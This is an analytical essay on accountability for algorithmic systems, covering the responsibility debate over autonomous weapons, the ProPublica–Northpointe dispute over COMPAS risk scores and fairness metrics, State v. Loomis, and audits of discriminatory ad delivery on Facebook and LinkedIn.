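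Heller applies the same comparison to responsibility. Commanders and programmers are guilty of a war crime if they use an autonomous weapon to commit one intentionally or knowing that one will almost certainly result, and sometimes if they recklessly take that risk. The number of people involved may even help prosecutors. If a weapon mistakes police officers for soldiers, a programmer who tested the software may have known about the flaw even if the commander did not. If nobody knew, nobody is guilty, but the law also excuses a soldier who sincerely mistakes an ambulance for a tank. He concludes that autonomous weapons create a distinctive problem only if they make such mistakes more often than people do.

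Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objects to comparing humans with autonomous weapons. Armies mostly combine people with software, as in the Israeli programs that recommend targets in Gaza, so many errors come from both. Programmers choose the data, software suggests the target, and an officer approves it. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* likewise recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones. Bo adds that nobody has good statistics on how often soldiers choose the wrong target. She thinks the existing lack of accountability does not excuse new gaps and is a reason to reform the law, perhaps by paying more attention to failures of supervision and to foreseeable risks.

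Schwarz and Renic also question the evidence that machines are accurate, some of which came from companies that sell the technology. One figure, of nearly 95 percent certainty in recognising weapons, came from a promotional video for a product intended for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Even if that figure held in war, most of the people a detector flags could be unarmed. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 people in a district carry guns, and that a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of the armed people and 95 percent of the unarmed. It would flag 19 armed people and 99 unarmed ones, so more than four in five of those flagged would be unarmed. A soldier might do worse, but finding out would require a test in the same conditions.

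In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller responds by accepting that companies exaggerate. He would permit an autonomous weapon only where it obeys the law at least as well as soldiers do, and would require the state that wants to use it to prove this. He expects machines to meet the standard sooner in the air and at sea than in crowded cities, where they may never meet it. He also argues that armies can train machines in more situations than they can train soldiers in, and that no exercise can recreate the fear of death. He says that his prediction could turn out to be false, whereas his critics assume that people are better and never say what evidence would change their minds.

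Heller is right that if a weapon would clearly save civilians, its opponents need a strong reason to forbid it. But his test requires the statistics that Bo says are missing, and the state that has to prove its case also controls most of the records. A comparison of error rates can also leave out the number of attacks. If autonomous weapons halve wrongful killings per attack but are so cheap and safe for their users that an army attacks four times as often, the number of wrongful killings doubles. The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that such weapons could make it easier for democracies to go to war, though he notes that most modern weapons have had the same effect. A thousand drones running the same flawed software could also all mistake ambulances for tanks.

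### Opacity and trained judgment

Opacity weakens many of the replies to the responsibility gap. Officers cannot weigh a risk that nobody can estimate, and if nobody understood the system, it is hard to trace a harm to someone who did. Wood and Rebera describe software that flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons its users could not have predicted. If the software only warns a guard, he can look at the video, see that the person has no weapon and do nothing. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon, the weapon may attack before anyone looks. Its users cannot easily limit it to situations where it is safe, because they do not know what kinds of mistakes it makes.

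Wood and Rebera nevertheless think that good human judgment can reduce these dangers. They draw on Aristotle's view that a person of good character learns to see what a situation requires without working it out from rules. A skilled animal handler knows from small signs what a dog is about to do. A soldier can get to know an opaque system in a similar way, which includes recognising when it is near its limits.

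They also treat judgment as a resource that people can use up. In their view, officers should consider an opaque system only if they would otherwise become too overloaded to decide well. In their example, a commander can handle the present threats but expects to be overloaded if the enemy opens another front. She should first look for more predictable software or for subordinates who can help. If neither is enough, she might let an opaque system sort surveillance data, or let it choose and attack targets by itself, but only incoming missiles and drones. They think officers who lack the honesty or courage to recognise their own limits should not have access to such systems.

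The advice to start with a narrow task is sensible, but the comparison with an animal handler is less convincing. Handlers see their dog's behaviour every day and soon find out when they have misread it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people can trust expert intuition only if the environment is regular and the expert has had a good chance to learn from feedback. An officer who approves distant strikes may never learn whether the dead were fighters. And because the system is frequently retrained, the officer's experience may be with a version that is no longer in use.

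Wood and Rebera's rule for deciding when to delegate has a similar weakness. They recommend using an opaque system when a commander's judgment is about to fail, which may be when she is least able to assess herself and the system. They recognise that tiredness and automation bias affect such decisions, and suggest postponing deployment until a tired officer has recovered, but an army under attack may not be able to wait. They support their proposal with philosophical argument and examples, and do not measure whether officers trained in this way make fewer mistakes with opaque systems. Their case is stronger when an army sets limits on a system's use before a crisis. An officer can restrict a system to incoming missiles over an empty stretch of sea without any feel for how its network works.

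## Audits of criminal risk scores

Outsiders can check criminal risk scores much more easily than military targeting software. American courts and jails often have to release their records, while armies rarely publish those that would show how often their software is wrong. Outsiders can obtain the risk scores, look up who was arrested again and count the mistakes. The best-known audit of this kind examined COMPAS and started a dispute about racial bias in which both sides' main figures were correct.

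### What COMPAS is and what is secret about it

Northpointe, a company now called equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. By 2018 American agencies had assessed more than a million people with it, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Its input is a 137-item questionnaire that staff complete from the person's criminal file and an interview. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives examples, such as whether the person's parents have ever been to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software produces several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of any new crime and one for violent crime. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Each score ranks the person against a reference population, so an 8 does not mean an 80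 percent chance of reoffending.

Judges, probation officers and parole boards see these scores. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) listed nine states where judges received risk assessments of this kind at sentencing. Defendants may see their scores too. The report on Eric Loomis, whose appeal led to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), contained a bar for each of three kinds of risk and 21 questions and answers about his record. Neither he nor the judge could find out how the software had weighted the answers, because Northpointe treats that as a trade secret. Shortly before *Machine Bias* appeared, the company told ProPublica that the formula includes education and employment, but withheld the calculations.

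COMPAS is opaque because the company keeps its weights secret, and secrecy is the simplest of Burrell's three kinds of opacity. According to its documentation, COMPAS adds up weighted subscales and two ages, much like the county's points table but with more rows. A competent clerk could probably follow the calculation if the company published the weights.

### ProPublica's audit in Broward County

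ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method:

1. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, since the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release.
2. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong.
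3. They counted someone as a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing court did not count.
4. They treated medium and high scores alike as a prediction of reoffending, and compared predictions with outcomes for the 7,214 people whom they could follow for two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
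| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Share of reoffenders the score missed | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score, while white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than black reoffenders to have a low one. Counting only high scores as predictions of reoffending widened the relative gap, with false positive rates of 16 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. The violence score did badly for everyone, since only 20 percent of the people it flagged went on to commit a violent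 offence.

ProPublica also ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The model estimated that black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even after allowing for age, sex, criminal history and actual reoffending. Unlike the error rates, which describe how the mistakes were distributed between the two groups, the regression is supposed to show that the score treats otherwise similar people differently.

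Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both races. Defendants with a medium or high score had about a 60 percent chance of rearrest, whether they were black or white. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp reanalysed the same data. According to CJI, the research institute where Bechtel worked, they found no evidence of predictive bias by race. ProPublica accepted that the 60 percent figure was the same for both races but answered that the remaining 40 percent of predictions were wrong in very different ways for the two groups.

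### Why both sides were right

The two sides were dividing by different numbers. Northpointe started from the people with a medium or high score and asked how many reoffended, which is what a judge wants to know. ProPublica started from the people who did not reoffend and asked how many had been flagged, which matters more to a defendant who intends to stay out of trouble. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation connects these quantities:

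FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags.
- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score does not flag.

The equation follows from counting people. The score correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders. For each of them, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend. With a PPV of 0.6, that is two people wrongly flagged for every three correctly flagged. The false positive rate is the number wrongly flagged divided by the number of non-reoffenders, so the equation also includes *p*/(1 − *p*), the number of reoffenders per non-reoffender.

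Suppose a risk score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The groups differ only in their base rates.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders the score flags (60%) | 300 | 240 |
| All flagged people, if 60% of them reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Wrongly flagged people | 200 | 160 |
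| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 27% |

By ProPublica's measure, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in Broward County reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a score with the same positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who reoffend) for both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both. If the false negative rates are equal, the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate, because a larger share of its members is wrongly flagged and a smaller share does not reoffend.

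*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. The first of its three conditions is that scores be calibrated, so that among people given a 30 percent risk, 30 percent of each group reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal.

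Even if Northpointe had published its whole formula in 2016, both sides could therefore have kept their figures and their positions in this part of the dispute. The equation contains none of the model's weights or inputs, and anyone can calculate its terms from the scores and the arrest records. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies however a score is calculated, even by a panel of judges.

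A county can still choose which inequality to accept. In the example, it could lower the first group's false positive rate to 27 percent and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the score would then miss 60 percent of that group's reoffenders instead of 40. For Broward, Chouldechova calculates that the same step would miss about 70 percent of black reoffenders. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ, for instance by setting a higher cutoff for one group. But a black and a white defendant with the same score could then get different treatment because of their race, which many people would consider the clearest form of discrimination.

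The gap can be harmful and unfair even though it is unavoidable. Chouldechova imagines a rule that gives flagged people the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the two differ by twelve months, Broward's false positive rates imply that black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average about two and a half months longer than white defendants who would not have. The equation implies that recalculating the score can only exchange one inequality for another, so the remedy has to come from what officials do with a high score or from changing whatever makes the base rates differ. Where a high score brings help, such as a place on a treatment programme, the same gap could be an advantage.

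### Arrests as a measure of crime

All of these calculations treat a new arrest as a new crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Many people whom an audit counts as law-abiding may therefore have reoffended without getting caught.

This would matter less if the police caught everybody at the same rate. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new crime, and that the police arrest 300 of them in one neighbourhood and 200 in the other. An auditor would record base rates of 30 and 20 percent, even though people in both neighbourhoods reoffend at the same rate. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both, the false positive rates would be 17 and 10 percent. The auditor could not tell from the records whether the difference came from crime or from policing. Northpointe's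 defence has the same problem, because a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still reproduce a bias in who gets arrested.

Detention leaves the same gap in an audit as in the imaginary county's records, because nobody can test predictions about people who are in jail. If judges release only the high scorers who seem less risky for other reasons, the high scorers in the data will look safer than high scorers in general.

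A judge deciding whether to release a defendant needs to know what the defendant will do in the months before trial, including whether they will come to court. The audit instead measured new offences over two years and left out the separate COMPAS score for failing to appear. ProPublica had a good reason to use two years, since Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, names that period in its guide. The audit therefore tells us more about whether COMPAS does what Northpointe says than about whether it suits the county's bail hearings.

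Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in ProPublica's two-year file. ProPublica had dropped non-reoffenders whom it could not follow for two years but kept reoffenders from the same late period. The file therefore contained over 40 percent more reoffenders than it should have, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36 percent to 45. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive rates, which depend only on non-reoffenders, but it lowers the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffended. If COMPAS flagged the same proportion of the remaining reoffenders, that share was about 52 percent, not the 61 percent that ProPublica reported. Many researchers used the file to test their own definitions of fairness before anyone published the error. Barenstein could find it only because ProPublica had released its data,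 whereas Northpointe never released its formula.

### Did ProPublica misread the role of age?

Secrecy matters much more for ProPublica's regression, because a regression can separate the effect of race from that of age only if it models the effect of age correctly. Rudin, Wang and Coker argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) that ProPublica's regression modeled it incorrectly.

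Northpointe's documentation describes a formula in which each extra year of age lowers the raw score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this without seeing the formula by looking at people with no known criminal history who were facing their first arrest. Such people should have the lowest possible score for their age, so if the documentation were right, their scores plotted against age would form a straight line. Instead, each extra year lowers the general score by about 0.056 points up to the age of 33, by 0.032 from then until 50, and by 0.021 after that.

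In Broward, race is correlated with age. If youth raises the score more than a regression allows for, some of the effect of youth can appear as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica assumed a straight line for age. ProPublica's published model instead sorts defendants into three age bands, but the objection still largely holds, because a band from 25 to 45 treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. Rudin and colleagues estimate that age alone would make the two defendants' raw scores differ by about 0.7 points.

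After subtracting the estimated effect of age, they predicted the rest of the general score with and without race as an input. Their best model's typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without. They infer that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This is good evidence against treating the 45 percent figure as established, but it does not show that COMPAS is fair. Rudin and colleagues lacked the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, which may be related to race, and only the company could confirm their reconstruction. Their analysis also does not change the error rates. They report that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, so the gap in error rates can arise without any hidden racial variable.

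A published formula would have made the reconstruction unnecessary. Anyone could have changed a defendant's age, kept everything else the same and calculated the new score.

### Simple rivals and the price of secrecy

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared COMPAS's predictions with those of people who had no training in criminal justice. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants and guessed who would reoffend within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS.

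Dressel and Farid also fitted simple statistical models to the data. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a model using the seven facts the volunteers had seen was right 66.6 percent of the time, against 65.4 percent for COMPAS. A model using only two facts, age and the number of previous convictions, had almost the same accuracy and racial bias as COMPAS.

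The result about lay people has held up less well than the one about simple models. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment under similar conditions, people again did about as well as the software, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each guess whether they were right. Judges seldom get such quick feedback, so the original experiment probably overstated how well people predict reoffending. The result about simple models is consistent with a 2022 systematic review, *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, which found that simple methods of predicting reoffending performed about as well as complex ones.

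equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* makes two complaints about the study. One is that Dressel and Farid did not test their models on outside data. This is reasonable, since a model fitted to Broward's records has an advantage there over a product designed for use in many places. The other is that they wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of these items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The correction may well be right, but it hardly helps the case for secrecy. If the risk score uses only a few facts, there is less of an invention to protect, and the company could end the confusion by listing them.

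Courts seem to have gained little from the secrecy. Rudin and colleagues accept that trade secrets can reward companies for research, and that COMPAS took years of work. But they say academics have been willing to build equally accurate models at no cost to the courts, including some that a judge could memorise. Secrecy might stop defendants from tailoring their interview answers, but a score based on age and convictions doesn't need that protection, because defendants can't change either by answering cleverly. These practical points support Rudin's general case for interpretable models.

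Secrecy harms people whose files contain mistakes. If staff get 1 percent of 137 answers wrong, about three questionnaires in four contain at least one error, though not every error affects the risk score. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner, was denied parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score and noticed the wrong entry only afterwards. He could show that the entry was wrong, but without the formula he could not show that it had changed his score. A simple public formula would not prevent such mistakes. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a much simpler scoring system, and the man killed a bystander after his release. But an outsider who knows the formula can work out what difference an error made.

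### State v. Loomis

The leading American ruling on secret risk scores came from Wisconsin in July 2016, two months after ProPublica's report. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three risks. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. He was sentenced to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

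Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, in three ways:

- Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula.
- They have a right to an individual sentence, and COMPAS describes groups.
- The score took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 answers in his report and argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong. Checking the answers could reveal false data but not faulty weights. If the software counted a juvenile arrest as heavily as an armed robbery, Loomis could verify that both entries were correct and never learn of the problem. The court's reasoning on sex was even weaker. It held that using sex as a factor promotes accuracy,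 even though the parties disagreed about how COMPAS used it and nobody in court could say who was right.

It did limit what judges may do. They may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that contains a score must also warn the judge that:

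- the company has refused to disclose how it weights the factors;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk people;
- some studies suggest that COMPAS may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool uses a national comparison sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment;
- the corrections department was meant to use it for treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

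These limits are hard to apply. For an offender who will get either probation or prison, deciding that supervision is unsafe means choosing prison, so a score that may influence one conclusion will influence the other. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the limits by writing separately that courts may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it. The warnings have a different weakness, which is that they give a judge reason to doubt the score but no guidance on how much to doubt it. A judge who learns that some studies found racial disparities still does not know whether to read a black defendant's 8 as a 7 or a 5, and the written record would look much the same whether the judge followed the warning or ignored it.

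The ruling also left open what should happen when a score changes a sentence. The Supreme Court relied on the trial judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Experiments are needed to measure how much scores influence judges, since a judge's own account is poor evidence.

Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to submit a brief, but the court refused it without explanation. She also cited a study in which a model using four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) did as well as COMPAS. The court therefore had evidence that accuracy did not depend on the secret formula, but it considered only whether the Constitution allowed the secrecy and did not ask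 whether the state needed it.

### Newer rules and tools

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Software may still support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. The ban would cover a program that predicted who would commit crimes from their age, address and friends. It probably does not cover most uses of a tool like COMPAS, because a judge or probation officer also considers the offence and the person's conduct. Such tools come under the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems. Like the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, the ban depends on the word "solely", so an agency can escape it by adding even a perfunctory human assessment.

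European tools also show that disputes over a risk score can continue after its formula is published. The Dutch probation service has used OxRec, which Oxford researchers developed from the records of released Swedish prisoners and published in full. Its predictors include income and the deprivation of a person's neighbourhood. Because these are public, critics can object to them directly, without the guesswork that COMPAS required. An official reviewer can also recalculate any score by hand to check that the probation service's software applies the formula correctly. Testing whether weights derived from Swedish prisoners suit Dutch offenders still requires data on Dutch outcomes, just as Wisconsin needed its own validation of COMPAS. Publishing the formula also doesn't settle whether living in a poor neighbourhood should count against a person at all.

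Michigan planned to begin testing a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The levels affect how freely prisoners can move and which activities and courses they can join. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the state developed the system with Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation, and will update its assessments with real-time data instead of waiting for scheduled reviews. Recidiviz says its wider platform uses AI, but the state has not said whether this system does. It also has not announced what information the system uses, whether staff can overrule it or how anyone will check it for bias.

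The corrections department expects predictions of future violence to become about 30 percent more accurate but has not explained how it calculated the figure, which could mean several things. If the present system flags 100 prisoners as dangerous and 20 of them turn violent, the new one might flag 100 of whom 26 turn violent, which would be a real improvement. It might instead catch 30 percent more of the violent prisoners, which any system can do by flagging more people. Overall accuracy, the measure in most headlines about COMPAS, would be even less informative, because if 5 percent of prisoners are violent in a given year, a system that predicts no violence is right 95 percent of the time.

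Outside guidance will not fill this gap. *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) introduces worked examples from the Council on Criminal Justice, including one on AI classification in state prisons. The examples give officials questions to ask before buying a tool, but they are hypothetical and do not rate any product.

Michigan says it will use the pilot to test how well the tool works before deciding whether to extend it. This will be difficult because a prisoner in a stricter unit has fewer chances to attack anyone. If he stays peaceful, the restrictions may have worked or the prediction may have been wrong. The state could learn more by scoring the same prisoners under the old and new systems, recording both predictions in advance and examining the prisoners whom only one system flags. It would also have to publish error rates and base rates for each racial group. Without both, nobody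 could tell whether unequal error rates came from a biased tool or from different base rates, the question that divided ProPublica and Northpointe.

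## Audits of online advertising

ProPublica could audit COMPAS because it could obtain both the scores and the arrest records under a public-records law. Advertising platforms keep the equivalent records private. The people affected seldom complain because they may not know they were excluded. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out, for example, that women might not realise that a job advert went only to men. Researchers have therefore had to produce their own evidence, at first by posing as users and later by buying adverts.

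### How a platform decides who sees an advert

Besides a budget and a description of the audience, an advertiser gives the platform a goal, such as getting as many clicks as possible. The description only settles who *may* see the advert. Whenever someone in that audience opens a page, the platform's software runs an auction among all the adverts aimed at that person, and it usually places the bids too. At Meta, which owns Facebook, the advert with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

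total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the software's prediction of how likely a viewer is to click, or do whatever else the advertiser wants, based on how people responded to earlier adverts. Weighting bids by this rate makes commercial sense because an advertiser who wants clicks gains little from viewers who ignore the advert.

Suppose a warehouse bids €2 for each click on a job advert and targets adults of both sexes. Ben and Anna each open Facebook. If we ignore the quality score, there are two ways only Ben might see the advert.

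| | Predictions differ: Ben | Predictions differ: Anna | Competition differs: Ben | Competition differs: Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a click | 3% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Value of the job advert | €0.06 | €0.04 | €0.06 | €0.06 |
| Value of the best rival advert | €0.05 | €0.05 | €0.05 | €0.08 |
| Advert shown | job | rival | job | rival |

On the left, the software has learned from earlier warehouse adverts that people like Ben click more often. Anna is two-thirds as likely to click as Ben, but she never sees the advert because it loses every auction for her. On the right, the two are equally likely to click, but a clothes shop pays more to reach women. The warehouse asked for neither result. Real auctions vary from moment to moment, so skews are usually partial. But a wrong prediction about Anna can last, because the platform gets no clicks from people who never see the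 advert. A hiring algorithm that stops recommending graduates of an unfamiliar college has the same problem.

### Posing as searchers and users

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that searches for her name brought up an advert suggesting that she had been arrested, although the advertiser had no arrest record for her. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), she tested whether such adverts depended on race. She took 63 first names given mostly to black or mostly to white American babies, and collected 2,184 full names of real people who had them. She then searched for each full name on google.com and on the Reuters news site, which carried adverts supplied by Google.

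Many of the adverts came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. On the Reuters site, searches for black-identifying names were 25 percent more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest. The company's adverts mentioned arrest in 86 percent of cases for the name DeShawn and 29 percent for Geoffrey, though the figure for Dustin, a mostly white name, was 81 percent. On google.com, nearly all of the company's adverts mentioned arrest, and the larger difference was in which names brought them up. By the counts in Sweeney's tables, 366 of the company's 432 adverts there appeared for black-identifying names. The adverts appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone of that name.

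Sweeney could not establish why adverts suggesting an arrest appeared more often for black-sounding names, because two explanations fit the adverts she saw. Google let advertisers supply several versions of an advert and gradually favoured whichever got more clicks. Instant Checkmate might have written the arrest version mainly for black-sounding names, though it told her that it assigned the wording by last name. Or it might have supplied the same versions for all names, and searchers might have clicked on "Arrested?" more often when the name sounded black, in which case the software would have learned the prejudice from the public.

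Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used a program called AdFisher to run automated browsers in randomly assigned groups. AdFisher set the gender on Google's advert preferences page to male for one group and female for the other, sent both groups to the same job sites, and then collected the adverts they received. Adverts from a career coaching service for jobs paying more than $200,000 appeared 1,852 times for the male group and 318 times for the female group.

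Because AdFisher assigned the gender setting at random, this is good evidence that the setting caused the difference. Datta and colleagues still could not say who was responsible. The coaching service might have asked for men, other advertisers might have outbid it for women, or Google's software might have predicted fewer clicks from women. The users were also simulated, so the study did not measure how many real women missed the advert.

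In their other experiment, browsers that visited websites about substance abuse began to receive adverts for a rehabilitation centre, but the page where Google shows users what it has inferred about them did not change. Anyone who relied on that page would have concluded that Google was not using those visits.

### Buying adverts with identical targeting

Researchers who buy the adverts themselves know what targeting was requested, so they can rule it out as the reason an advert reaches some groups more than others. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts. In each experiment they ran the adverts at the same time with the same targeting and changed one feature, such as the budget or the picture.

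Budget alone changed the gender mix of the audience. Audiences were over 55 percent men for adverts with very low daily budgets and under 45 percent men for those with high budgets. This fits the right-hand side of the table, which shows that women cost more to reach. A small charity could therefore end up advertising mainly to men because its budget is low.

Pictures had a larger effect on who saw an advert. Facebook showed a bodybuilding advert to an audience more than 75 percent male, and a cosmetics advert to one more than 90 percent female. Viewers' clicks might have caused this, so Ali and colleagues made some pictures 98 percent transparent, which left people seeing a white square while the file still contained the image. When these adverts targeted everyone in the United States, the people shown them were about 60 percent male for "masculine" pictures and about 45 percent male for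 "feminine" ones. Viewers could not have reacted to a difference they could not see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would respond. Auditors can rarely infer a system's inner workings from its outputs this clearly.

The skew also affected job adverts. In the most extreme case, adverts for lumber work reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. The audience for supermarket cashier adverts was 85 percent women, and the audience for taxi driver adverts was 75 percent black. Facebook does not report race, so the researchers uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of North Carolina and black voters from others, and inferred each user's race from the region where the advert appeared.

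A platform that shows ads for lumber jobs mostly to men could answer that more men are qualified for the work, and American law allows employers to prefer people with genuine occupational qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this defence with ads for pairs of real jobs that required similar qualifications but came from employers or industries with different proportions of women.

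| Job | Advert expected to reach more women | Advert expected to reach fewer women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Instacart (over 50% of drivers are women) | Domino's (2%) |
| Software engineer | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | Nvidia (19% of all staff) |
| Sales associate | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) | Leith Automotive (17.9% in car dealerships) |

If delivery depended only on qualifications, the two adverts in a pair should have reached the same proportion of women. On Facebook the proportions differed in all nine comparisons, three for each job, and the advert for the employer with more women in its workforce always reached the higher proportion. This is strong evidence against the defence based on qualifications. It does not prove that the software used gender itself, since it might, for example, have favoured Instacart customers when showing Instacart's advert, and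 women might more often have been customers. Whatever the cause, a driver who would do either job equally well has less chance of hearing about one of them.

On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. The ninth barely crossed the threshold, and at least one of nine such tests would cross it by chance about 37 percent of the time. The result is reassuring, but the evidence is weaker than for Facebook. LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from county, which LinkedIn hid for roughly a third or more of the viewers. The samples were also small. If women make up 45 percent of one advert's viewers and 40 percent of the other's, the test detects the difference with 1,000 viewers for each advert but not with 400.

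These adverts ran on each platform with the goal of finding people likely to apply. When Imana and colleagues instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three comparisons for each job remained significant. The advertiser's goal therefore contributes to the skew without fully explaining it.

### The American settlement and its remedy

The US government sued Facebook over housing adverts in 2019, and in 2022 the Justice Department reached a settlement under which Meta built a *variance reduction system*. It works like this:

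1. The system takes the people whom the advertiser's targeting allows and looks at all the adverts they saw on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The share of those showings, or *impressions*, that went to women is the *eligible ratio* for women. It does the same for men and for racial groups.
2. Once the new advert is running, the system calculates each group's share of its impressions, the *delivery ratio*.
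3. It adds up the differences between the two ratios and halves the total. If the eligible ratios for men and women are 50 and 50 percent and the delivery ratios are 40 and 60, the "variance" is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 percent. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men.
4. Software then raises or lowers the bids for particular viewers to reduce the variance.

Users state their own gender, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The gender calculation excludes impressions that go to people of unknown gender. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is about how to correct a skew when such data are missing. For housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement requires variance to be no more than 10 percent by gender in 91.7 percent of adverts, and no more than 10 percent by estimated race in 81 percent.

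The example of Ben and Anna shows a weakness in this remedy. On the left of the table, the job advert was worth €0.06 for Ben and €0.04 for Anna, and the rival advert was worth €0.05. If the system multiplies the bid for Anna by 1.3, the job advert is worth €0.052 and she sees it too. If it instead multiplies the bid for Ben by 0.8, the job advert is worth €0.048 and neither of them sees it. Both changes remove the gap, but the second does so without helping anybody, which philosophers call levelling down.

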